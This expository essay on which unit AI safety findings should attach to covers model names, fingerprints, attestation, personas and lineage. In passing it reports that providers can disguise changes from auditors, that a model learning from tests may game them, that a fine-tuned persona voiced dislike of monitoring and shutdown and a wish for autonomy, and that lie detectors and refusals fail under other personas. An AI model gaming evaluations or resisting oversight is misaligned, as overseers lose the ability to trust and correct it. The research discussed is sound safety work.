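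They sent requests in batches of 100, all from a single US account at a stable internet address. Every request used the same prompt, the same limit on answer length and the same seed, the number that starts the random choice of words. The temperature, which controls how much randomness enters that choice, was zero. Only the time varied between batches, so any variation in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI's side.

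| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

No model name came close to having a single fingerprint. Two randomly chosen `gpt-4.1` responses have at most a 7.2% chance of sharing a fingerprint, because the most common one appeared in only 7.2% of responses. Even for the name whose fingerprint varied least, the chance is at most 18.8%. An evaluator who recorded the fingerprint during a test would rarely have seen it again.

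However, the fingerprints probably depend on the model as well as on hardware and serving software. The general name `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the version dated August 2024, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name pointed to that version. `gpt-4.1` likewise shared 156 with its dated version. No other pair of names had any fingerprint in common, though we would expect some overlap between the other versions if the fingerprints recorded only hardware and serving software.

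Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, and the figures support this. But the figures don't show that the models' behaviour changed, because the study counted fingerprints without comparing the answers, and a new fingerprint may reflect a different chip or a new release of the serving software. By the definitions above, a name is unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations, and OpenAI has not published enough about the fingerprint for outsiders to tell which differences are material. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a matching answer either, since OpenAI warns in its guide of a small chance that responses will still differ.

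There is some evidence that pinned versions behave more steadily than their fingerprints suggest. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). They detected no change in any of them, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which they followed from June to December 2025. They did detect a change in the GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The monitoring covered an earlier period than the fingerprint study, so it can't settle what happened in spring 2026. But both results could hold for the same months, because the monitoring compared averages over many requests, and those averages would stay level if requests kept rotating through the same pool of servers.

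Outsiders may soon lose even this imperfect signal. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface leaves it out.

### Attestation by hardware

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two ways to establish which configuration produced an answer. Cryptographic attestation works from inside the provider's data centre. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the program running there from unnoticed tampering. The steps are as follows:

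1. The provider loads the model into the sealed environment and commits to its weights and serving configuration, for example by recording their hashes.
2. The hardware issues a signed report that ties a cryptographic key to exactly that configuration.
3. The service signs each answer with the key.
4. An auditor checks the signature on an answer and compares the report with the one from the day of the safety test.

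If the reports match, the auditor knows without seeing the weights that the tested configuration produced the answer. Any change to what the provider committed to yields a different report, even if the provider has tuned the change to give the old answers to an auditor's questions.

The method works only if the provider takes part and sets up the environment honestly. A provider that controls the whole chain of attestation could still cheat. The attestation report also covers only what runs inside the sealed environment, so a misuse filter on an ordinary server could change without changing the report. Ristea and Mavroudis note that AI does not yet have systems for managing keys at commercial scale. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a given model produced an answer while keeping the model secret, are slow to compute. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that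 takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

Even if attestation were easy to provide, it would be as strict as a hash. A harmless software update would produce a new report, so auditors would need a list of accepted reports. If each fingerprint in the OpenAI study stood for a separate configuration, the list for `gpt-4.1` would have grown to 223 entries in two months. Someone would still have to decide which entries the old safety test covers.

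### Fingerprinting by behaviour

When a service is tested for safety, an outsider can record how it responds to chosen prompts and check later whether it still responds that way. This needs no help from the provider, but it gives only a probability that the service is unchanged.

The method of Chauvin and colleagues from 2025 uses a single letter, "x", as its prompt and asks for one token, or word piece, in reply. Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and these carry much more information than the chosen token does. The auditor collects one batch of replies at the start and another later, and averages each token's log probability within each batch. The difference between the batches is

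$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where n is the number of tokens seen and the two terms are token i's averages in the first and second batches. These values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process many users' requests together. To find out how large S can get by chance, the auditor shuffles all the replies into two random batches, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the real one, the service has probably changed.

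In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. The researchers then ran it hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

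Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Their method works without them. At temperature zero a model normally picks its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change in the weights. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one the model picks. A small change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

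To find border inputs, the auditor sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer, then samples each of these 50 times for reference. Later checks need only three samples from each of five prompts. If nothing has changed and both tokens in every pair are equally likely, a given prompt will produce the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4, so one prompt alone would be a poor test. The chance that all five prompts do so is 1 in 1,024.

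The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected the name of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion weights. A safety finding about the smaller model would have had almost no bearing on what customers then received under its name.

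Neither method identifies what caused a change or shows whether it matters for safety. A change of chips and a deliberate retraining can both set off the alarm. Ristea and Mavroudis want a fingerprint that ignores routine variation between servers, while these methods are designed to catch any lasting change, however small, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to rerun the safety tests. The methods can also miss changes that do matter for safety. A prompt as short as "x" is unlikely to trigger a misuse filter or a tool call, so a provider could weaken the filter without the auditor noticing.

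A provider can also hide a change by recognising the auditor's prompts and answering them as the old model would. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the prompts as ordinary traffic and keeping some of them secret. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while those to the secret ones change, the auditor has reason to suspect concealment. Even so, Ristea and Mavroudis think fingerprinting can't prove a model's identity when the provider is determined to hide a change. They recommend attestation for regulators, who may face such a provider, and fingerprinting for researchers who mainly want to know whether a system has changed since an earlier study.

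### Identifiers that record a change

These techniques can reveal that a service has changed, but people also need a way to find the evidence about the earlier version. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers with two parts, one for the system and one for the particular instance, which is roughly a single chat session. The system part changes when the underlying model does. Because fine-tuning can change behaviour, a system A′ fine-tuned from system A gets a new system identifier, which links back to A's. An identifier can also lead to a description of the system, its test results and a database of past incidents.

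In the invented family, A2's identifier would link to A1's, and a customer could follow the link to the finding that A1 gave sycophantic answers to 30% of prompts. The customer would also see that the finding is about a different system. This seems better than giving both models the same name, which would hide the change, or unrelated names, which would hide the earlier finding. However, the link records only what the deployer declares, so checking whether A2 really descends from A1 would require a separate test.

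The host of the quantised copy could attach A2's identifier to it. Chan and colleagues call this instance spoofing, and suggest tying each identifier to a system's outputs in a way that others can verify. If A2's developer signed every genuine answer, the host could not produce the signature. But signatures don't help when the information behind an identifier is out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety testing.

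### Services that learn during use

So far each service has stayed the same between updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a service's weights change while people are using it. The Initiative said in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models. A memory feature is different because it stores a user's name or documents as text and leaves the weights unchanged. A provider can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

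The Initiative's example is an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies people, and it refuses less often. The evaluators' finding no longer describes CodeBot, even though nobody attacked it or released a new version.

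The problem gets worse when copies learn separately, which businesses might prefer if they want an assistant to pick up their own habits. Suppose a security firm and a school each get a copy of A2 that learns from its own users. Both copies start with the weights that evaluators tested, but a month later their weights differ from the tested ones and from each other. Attestation would produce a new report after every update. Behavioural fingerprinting might raise repeated alarms without showing whether a copy had learned the school's timetable or stopped refusing dangerous requests.

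One of the Initiative's proposals, a drift bound, requires a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and triggers a new evaluation if it strays too far. Because the distance is always measured from the tested state, many small changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed. Copies can still drift apart from each other. With a bound of 3 percentage points around a tested sycophancy rate of 20%, the school's copy could fall to 17% and the security firm's could rise to 23%, so a claim about "A2" would have to allow for the whole range.

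Each property that matters would also need its own bound and its own repeated test, because a copy could keep its sycophancy rate at 20% while becoming more likely to write malware. The Initiative warns that a model that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen snapshot of each copy, but they would need a new snapshot for every customer each time they wanted an up-to-date result.

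## Conversations and characters as units

A service such as A2 holds many conversations at once. In most, the assistant keeps the manner its developer trained, but in a few it may end up insisting that it is conscious. Some safety findings seem to be about what happens over one conversation, or about a character that appears in only some conversations.

Philosophers have worked out candidate units while asking which thing, if any, has beliefs and desires when a language model answers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. People who doubt that models have minds can still use these candidates in safety work, because a finding could be about any of them.

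The following case distinguishes them. A user discusses her plan to leave her job and open a café. A1 answers her first ten messages, then the provider moves the conversation to A2, which answers the next ten. She sees one assistant with one name throughout.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | What it is | How many in the café conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function fixed by an architecture and its weights | Two, which also answer many other users |
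| Physical instance | Particular hardware running a model for some period | At least one, and perhaps as many as there are answers |
| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Two |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last | One |

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for the thread as the unit of identity. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects to the model because it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no single description fits it. The first two objections don't matter for safety purposes, since it is easy to attach a finding to something that doesn't change. The third is a problem because a single rate for the whole model can hide large differences between contexts.

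Physical instances of a model correspond poorly to conversations. One answer in a conversation may come from a server in New York and the next from a server in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. A finding about particular hardware is useful mainly for faults in that hardware or its software, such as the platform-specific bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025.

That leaves the virtual instance and the thread, which differ only when the model changes mid-conversation. This already happens when a service switches between a standard model and a slower reasoning model. Chalmers wants our conversation partner to last as long as the conversation, and accepts that it may then span several sets of weights.

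### What connects one answer to the next

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that users who sense a lasting companion or assistant in a conversation are under an illusion. In a passage quoted by Keeling and Street (2026) in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he points out that each step is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, linked to the next only by the text of the conversation and the similarity of the weights. He considers these links far too weak to sustain a companion or assistant.

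Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text passes between steps. In a transformer, the type of network they discuss, components called attention heads compute two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information. The serving software stores both in the KV cache. At a later token, each head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and combines the stored values according to how well their keys match. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

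Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations for "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote any of the new line, and attention carried them forward until the line ended in that word.

Birch could answer that the cache is computed from the text and the weights, so in a sense it adds nothing to them. Beckmann and Butlin accept that when a conversation moves to another server, providers usually rebuild the cache by running the same model over the text again. They think this preserves the instance, or at least recreates its states faithfully, because the rebuilt cache is almost identical to the old one. Rebuilding is useful to safety investigators whether or not it counts as continuity. With the weights, the settings and the full text, including the system prompt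 and any hidden reasoning, they can restore an instance to nearly the state it was in before an incident and examine it.

A2 cannot do this for A1. One model cannot use another's keys and values, so A2 has to read the café conversation from the beginning and build its own cache. If the switch had come in the middle of the rhyme, after "His hunger", A2 might have finished with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, and for this reason they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

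Keeling and Street take the opposite view of the switch. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the model, in which each predicts what the other will do. They compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, where two players sustain a queen and a bard between them. On their account, the café adviser is real if crediting it with beliefs and aims is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. It can then survive the move to A2 because the conversation's text records what it has said so far. They offer this as a plausible position and leave open whether the underlying theory of mind is true.

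Threads and virtual instances each begin with a user's first message, so nobody can test them before release. They are useful units for investigating an incident, where harm may have built up over many messages. But a safety finding that people can rely on in advance has to be about something that recurs.

### Persona vectors

Characters do recur. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is the most familiar one. Researchers can now find some of the internal activity that goes with such traits, using a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In its simplest form it goes like this:

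1. Choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt the model to show it in one set of runs and to suppress it in another.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the network in both sets.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other.

$$v = \bar h_{\text{show}} - \bar h_{\text{suppress}}$$

The result, v, is the persona vector. If activations consisted of just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, v would be (4, 0), and only the first number would matter for sycophancy. To monitor the trait in a new conversation, researchers measure how far the activations h extend in the direction of v:

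$$\text{score} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, or subtract one.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. In further analyses, they did the same for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, explains that the score helps indicate whether a model is about to express the trait. Beckmann and Butlin report that the vectors also predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced, and that steering could control them. This might work because fine-tuning can in effect add the same list of numbers to the activations on every input. If that list points along a trait's vector, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. This would also help explain emergent misalignment,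 in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general.

A developer could therefore extract a sycophancy vector from A1 and check whether A2's activations have moved along it before running any large behavioural test. But the vectors for different traits tend to shift together during fine-tuning, so movement along the sycophancy vector might partly reflect another trait. The check also assumes that the vector still represents sycophancy in A2.

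Some evidence supports that assumption. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from pre-training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This shows that the vectors keep their effect through much further training, but not that equal scores mean equal amounts of the trait in an early checkpoint and the finished assistant.

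*Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model prompted to have a personality trait with a version fine-tuned to have it. On a personality questionnaire, the similarity of their activations stayed above 0.90 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction. This suggests that a prompt and fine-tuning can lead to the same persona. But both versions came from the same parent model and answered the same questions, so we would expect fairly high similarity anyway.

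### Personas as units

Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Beckmann and Butlin discuss at length, mapped characters more broadly. They had three open models answer questions as each of 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost", and averaged the activations for each character. A small number of directions accounted for 70% of the variance among these averages, with four in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ghosts and demons, and they named it the Assistant Axis.

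They also got a model to claim it was conscious by steadily steering a long conversation towards the model's own experience. Its activations drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, and the claims disappeared when the researchers kept the activations from drifting past a threshold. Chalmers calls this sort of character "Aura", because people write to him about having met one.

Beckmann and Butlin tested how Aura persists across answers. In an Aura conversation with Qwen 3 32B, they left the text unchanged and shifted only the cached activations for the model's own earlier answers, by about 15% along the axis. When asked ten times who it was, the model answered "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and "language model" every time with the altered one. On 12 other questions, the average Aura score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This preliminary result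 from one model suggests that a persona persists partly through attention to its own earlier activity.

Beckmann and Butlin develop two further candidates from this research. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance that stays within one persona. If A1 had drifted into Aura before the switch, the café conversation would contain at least three minds: A1's assistant, A1's Aura and whichever persona A2 adopted. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in one model that produces the model's behaviour whenever a given persona is active. A1's assistant is then a single mind, present in every conversation where A1 acts as the assistant, and A2's assistant is another.

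Defenders of the instance-persona view need a principled way to say when one persona has replaced another. They also have to explain what happens while the model reads the user's messages, because the persona seemed inactive then in another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments. The new persona also has access to everything in the cache, so it starts with another mind's memories. Defenders of the virtual instance can point to Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people think he survived as a changed man.

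The model-persona view needs stronger evidence because it requires personas to have natural boundaries and be recognisable across conversations. Otherwise, there would be no fact about whether two users had met the same persona. The evidence so far is that models tend to settle into certain patterns of behaviour and stay in them. For instance, training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models in closely similar directions, and models left the assistant persona only under sustained pressure. But a model can be drawn to two patterns that have no sharp boundary between them. The view also allows one mind to hold contradictory beliefs, if two users tell the same persona different stories.

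The model-persona has a practical advantage as a unit of assessment because evaluators can bring it back and test it again. They can't do that with a user's thread unless they have its full text. Beckmann and Butlin note that if training ever left a model with only one persona, the model-persona would coincide with the model. A finding about the assistant would then also apply to the model.

### Tests that never elicit the persona

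Until then, an average rate depends on which personas a test brings out. If w_k is the share of answers given in persona k, and r_k is the rate of sycophantic answers in that persona, then

$$\text{rate} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose that A1's 30% comes entirely from its assistant persona, and that a second persona, which appears only in long and emotional conversations, gives sycophantic answers 90% of the time. The 10,000 test prompts never elicit the second persona because they are single messages, and 100,000 single messages would not elicit it either. If 5% of the answers that real users get come from the second persona, the true rate is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 90% = 33%. That is only three points above the measured rate, even though users who encounter the second persona get sycophantic answers from it 90% of the time.

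These tendencies can be more serious than flattery. Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on just 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which the model claims to be conscious. The resulting persona also expressed a dislike of monitoring and shutdown and a desire for autonomy, although none of the training pairs were about those subjects.

A safety evaluation needs to do more than ask the model to play a villain. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a role, a shallow performance by the current persona, from the persona itself. They cite work by Berczi and Kim (2026) in which the helpful assistant refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a more deeply induced Voldemort did not. An evaluator who tested only the role might conclude that the model is safe in character. With access to the activations, the evaluator could check whether the model had left the assistant persona, or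 steer it out. However, steering may produce states that no real conversation would reach.

Monitors can also fail when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks a model's preference for a task. It was weak in the assistant and strong in an evil persona when the task was writing a phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) reported that a direction for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. A lie detector calibrated on the assistant may therefore give misleading readings when another persona is active.

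The rates measured on fresh prompts, 30% for A1 and 20% for A2, also may not predict how A2 behaves in the café conversation. A2 begins its half by reading ten answers that A1 wrote, and if A1 flattered the user, A2 has to continue a conversation in which the assistant flatters. Text alone can have a strong effect, as Afonin and colleagues (2025) and Ududec and colleagues (2026) showed when they moved models fully into the evil persona with carefully written conversations and no training. A2's rate in the second half could therefore be well above 20%, and we can infer little about it from A1's rate. To measure it, evaluators would have to test A2 on conversations that A1 had started.

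### Can a character outlast its weights?

Both of Beckmann and Butlin's persona views tie a persona to one model, so under either view it does not survive the switch to another model. Users often talk as if characters do survive. Loi starts with the remark "this is so Claude", which people make about text without knowing which version of Claude wrote it, or whether Claude wrote it at all. Loi compares this with recognising an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. The style is real even though a good imitator can reproduce it.

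Loi argues that if people can reliably recognise Claude's manner, the best explanation may be a real character, meaning an organised set of dispositions that lets us predict new responses. This would not show that the same individual is present each time, because another model could have the same character, and a conversation could continue after the character had gone. In the café conversation, the user might find the same character in A2 even if philosophers agreed that she was now talking to something else.

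Nobody has yet shown that people have this ability. Loi proposes a test in which raters judge unfamiliar answers with the branding and well-known phrases removed, across many tasks and with the model version specified. The raters may recognise only a stereotype. Even a positive result would be of limited use for safety, because two versions could weigh up a user's ideas in the same way and still differ in how often they help with a cyberattack. A familiar character could lead users to extend their trust from A1 to A2 without evidence.

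Developers can also try to preserve a character by writing it down. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave the same written identities to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. Each identity included a name, a fictional parent, a mission, ranked values, and rules about who may change it. With 16 identities and 32 test items, the three models produced 1,536 answers. These are the average scores for the first eight identities, in per cent:

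| What the items tested | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity | 75.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| Acting on its values and habits | 56.2 | 56.8 | 79.7 |
| Resisting false claims about it | 57.0 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
| Accepting only authorised changes | 85.2 | 61.7 | 89.1 |

The models were fairly close on recall but much further apart on behaviour. A company that moved an assistant from Sol to Luna could truthfully say that the assistant's declared identity had not changed, even though the assistant acted on it less consistently. Asking the assistant about itself would be a poor check. The models named their fictional parent when asked directly in all 48 combinations of model and identity, but they mentioned it in only one when asked to describe themselves briefly and say where they came from.

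The scores are rough because each model answered each item once per identity and an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, did the grading. Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers 12.5 percentage points lower on average. Zhao and Zhao started each model afresh, so their results don't show what happens when a running agent moves from one model to another with its memories, as the café adviser did.

### Units the law can hold to account

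Legal scholars need a unit for a different purpose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent had approved the connection under the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody can say what that agent was.

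The article distinguishes thin identification, which ties each action of an AI agent to a human who can answer for it, from thick identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because people will not supervise every decision their agents make. A fine or a lost licence deters an agent only if it hinders that agent's own goals, so a penalty that falls on a different agent achieves nothing. The argument requires AI agents to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

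Suppose the café adviser could also sign contracts, and A1 recommended a ruinous lease that A2 then signed. Good logs would be enough for thin identification, but thick identification is harder. The thread includes both steps, but its goals may have changed when A2 took over. Each virtual instance took only one of the steps, and both instances had ended by the time anyone complained. A persona has more coherent goals, but it has no assets and isn't listed in any register.

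Arbel and colleagues propose to create a suitable unit by law: the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It would have its own property and a digital certificate that authorises its actions. Its managers would want to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste its money or computing power. Badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that remained would behave like single agents with coherent goals. If an A-corp ran the café adviser, it would be liable for the lease whichever model signed it.

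The weak point is the prediction that competition will produce coherent goals, which nobody has been able to test. Coherent goals also might not be good, because flattering customers may be profitable. An A-corp could also replace A1 with A2 overnight and keep its certificate. A court would still know whom to fine, but the certificate, like a model's public name, would not show which version was giving the advice.

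## Lineage: what counts as descent and how it is established

The developer made A2 by training A1 further, so the two are connected even though their weights differ, their behaviour probably differs, and users may meet a different persona in each. A lineage is a set of models joined by links of this kind. It is attractive as a unit of assessment because it would cover versions that don't exist yet. For that to work, people have to agree which links count and be able to check whether a given model has them.

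### Three kinds of descent

It is easiest to describe a lineage as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows:

$$G = (M, E), \qquad E \subseteq M \times M$$

M is the set of models, and E is the set of pairs (parent, child) in which the child derives directly from the parent. Each pair is an arrow from parent to child, and a model's ancestors are all the models from which we can reach it by following arrows. In the invented family, arrows run from B to A1, and from A1 to A2 and the customer's fine-tuned version (C). Arrows also run from A2 to A3, A4 and A2's quantised copy, and from C to A4. The graph is not a tree, because A4 has two parents and a model in a tree has at most one.

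One model can "derive from" another in at least three senses: its weights may descend from the other's weights, it may have learned from the other's outputs, or the two may merely share a product name. Suppose the developer sells A1, A2 and A3 as versions of one assistant, while the customer sells A4 under its own brand.

| Model | Weights descend from A1's | Learned from outputs of A1 or its descendants | Carries the developer's product name |
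|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A3 | No | Yes, from A2's | Yes |
| A4 | Yes, by two routes | No | No |
| Quantised copy of A2 | Yes | No | Yes |

A customer who went by names would group A3 with A1 and leave out A4, although A4 is the one that contains A1's weights.

Real product names can be just as misleading. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) sorted 46 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family by their documented origins. Only ten started from NVIDIA's own weights, while 27 started from Alibaba's Qwen and nine from Meta's Llama. Even those ten may be linked to Qwen in another way, because NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate training data.

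### Cisco's definition and the hard cases

Cisco, a company that sells networking and security products, has published an explicit definition, which it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models have what Cisco calls shared provenance when a chain of cause and effect links their trained weights, and not otherwise. Any one of five conditions is enough:

- **Direct descent:** training of one model started from the trained weights of the other.
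- **Indirect descent:** one model is a student distilled from the other.
- **Mechanical transformation:** somebody quantised, pruned, merged or reformatted the weights. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little.
- **Identity:** one file is a byte-for-byte copy of the other.
- **Transitivity:** any chain of the above connects them.

By this definition A2, A3, A4 and the quantised copy all descend from A1.

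The constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as descent, including a shared architecture, a shared tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and a shared training objective. Cisco excludes them because, if resemblance were enough, a licence for one model might extend to every model with the same architecture, and audits would produce many false alarms.

Counting distillation as descent is the most debatable choice, because Cisco defines provenance by weights and a student may inherit none of its teacher's weights. A2 helped shape A3's weights, but only through its outputs. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use "lineage" more narrowly, for fine-tuning relationships. They liken distillation to cloning a model's knowledge without inheriting its parameters.

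Chang and colleagues explain that formal distillation creates a link under Cisco's constitution, but training on another model's synthetic data does not do so by itself. This boundary is hard to apply. Suppose A3's developer collected a million of A2's answers and trained a new network on them. One engineer might call this distillation and another might call it training on synthetic data, though the calculations and the resulting weights would be the same. A sharper rule could count training as distillation only if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its finished text. Dropping the distinction would be worse for Cisco's purposes, since so many models now learn from text that other models wrote. But the distinction is a drawback for safety work, where it matters whether the student picked up a harmful trait, regardless of what the engineers called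 the procedure.

Cisco does not count two sizes of one product family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, as related by descent. Each came from its own training run, so neither took weights from the other. A3 took no weights from A2 either, but distillation counts as descent because A2 influenced A3. The two Llamas resemble each other because the same developer trained both in similar ways. This distinction is sensible for a licence dispute. It is less helpful to an investigator tracing contaminated training data, because both sizes may have learned from that data.

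The exclusion does not cover every pair of sizes. If the developer made the smaller model by distilling or pruning the larger one, the pair meets one of the five conditions. Establishing descent between different-sized models in a family therefore requires finding out how the developer made the smaller one.

Cisco's list classifies two runs with the same recipe as independent, even if they start from the same random seed. This fits the causal definition. But if two runs matched in every detail, they would produce identical files, and a hash check would identify one as a copy of the other even though nobody had copied anything.

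Merging is a clear case of descent in one respect, because the parents' weights enter the calculation directly. If A4 is the plain average of A2 and C, we can rewrite it in terms of their common parent:

$$\theta_{A4} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{A2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{C} = \theta_{A1} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_{A2}-\theta_{A1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_{C}-\theta_{A1})$$

Here θ stands for a model's weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in A1, 0.60 in A2 and 0.44 in C. In A4, an equal blend of A2 and C, it is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.52. A4 keeps what both parents share from A1 and adds half of each parent's changes, so in this sense it is closer to A1, its grandparent, than the family tree suggests. The constitution sets no minimum share, so a blend of 99% C and 1% A2 would equally be A2's child.

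When a model has two parents, it also becomes unclear where a lineage ends. If somebody distils a student from A2 and an unrelated model, Z, the student is related to both. If relatedness were transitive, A2 and Z would be related too, though neither influenced the other, and a few such students could join most of the world's models into one family. Kinship is therefore not an equivalence relation and doesn't sort models into separate classes. A lineage with a definite membership needs a starting point and a direction, as in "all descendants of A1".

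The constitution also lists three kinds of evidence that can establish a link: official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints themselves, and authoritative third-party analysis. In doubtful cases Cisco labels the pair independent. It reasons that a false link can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, while other checks will catch a missed one. For safety, a missed link may be worse than a false one. If investigators have just found a backdoor in A1, testing an unrelated model by mistake wastes some of their time, but overlooking a real descendant leaves the backdoor in use.

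### Species as lineages

Biologists have argued for decades about a similar unit, the species. They used to treat a species as a class, which includes anything with the defining trait, wherever and whenever it exists. Gold is the usual example, since any atom with 79 protons is gold. But according to *The Ontological Status of Species* (1988), biologists have struggled to find traits that all members of a species have and nothing else has.

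In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978, online 2022), the philosopher David Hull argued instead that species can play their part in evolution only if they are individuals, meaning historical entities located in a particular stretch of space and time. An organism is an individual in this sense. Your liver and left hand have little in common, but both are parts of you because of how they are connected. Likewise, an animal is a tiger because of its ancestry, so an albino tiger is still a tiger, but an identical-looking animal that evolved on another planet would not be.

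The biologist Kevin de Queiroz developed the idea further. In *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species* (2005), he treats species as lineages of metapopulations (groups of connected populations). He denies that they need any of the properties that rival definitions required, such as reproductive isolation, the inability to breed with outsiders. In a passage quoted in *Two Invaders Instead of One*, he says that such lineages "only have to be evolving separately from other such lineages" to be species. Distinct looks, separate ecology and reproductive isolation can appear at different times as two lineages diverge, so biologists use them as evidence of separation. *A foundation monograph of Ipomoea (Convolvulaceae) in the New World* credits de Queiroz with distinguishing what species are from how biologists discover them, and adds that some borderline cases still depend on a taxonomist's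 judgement.

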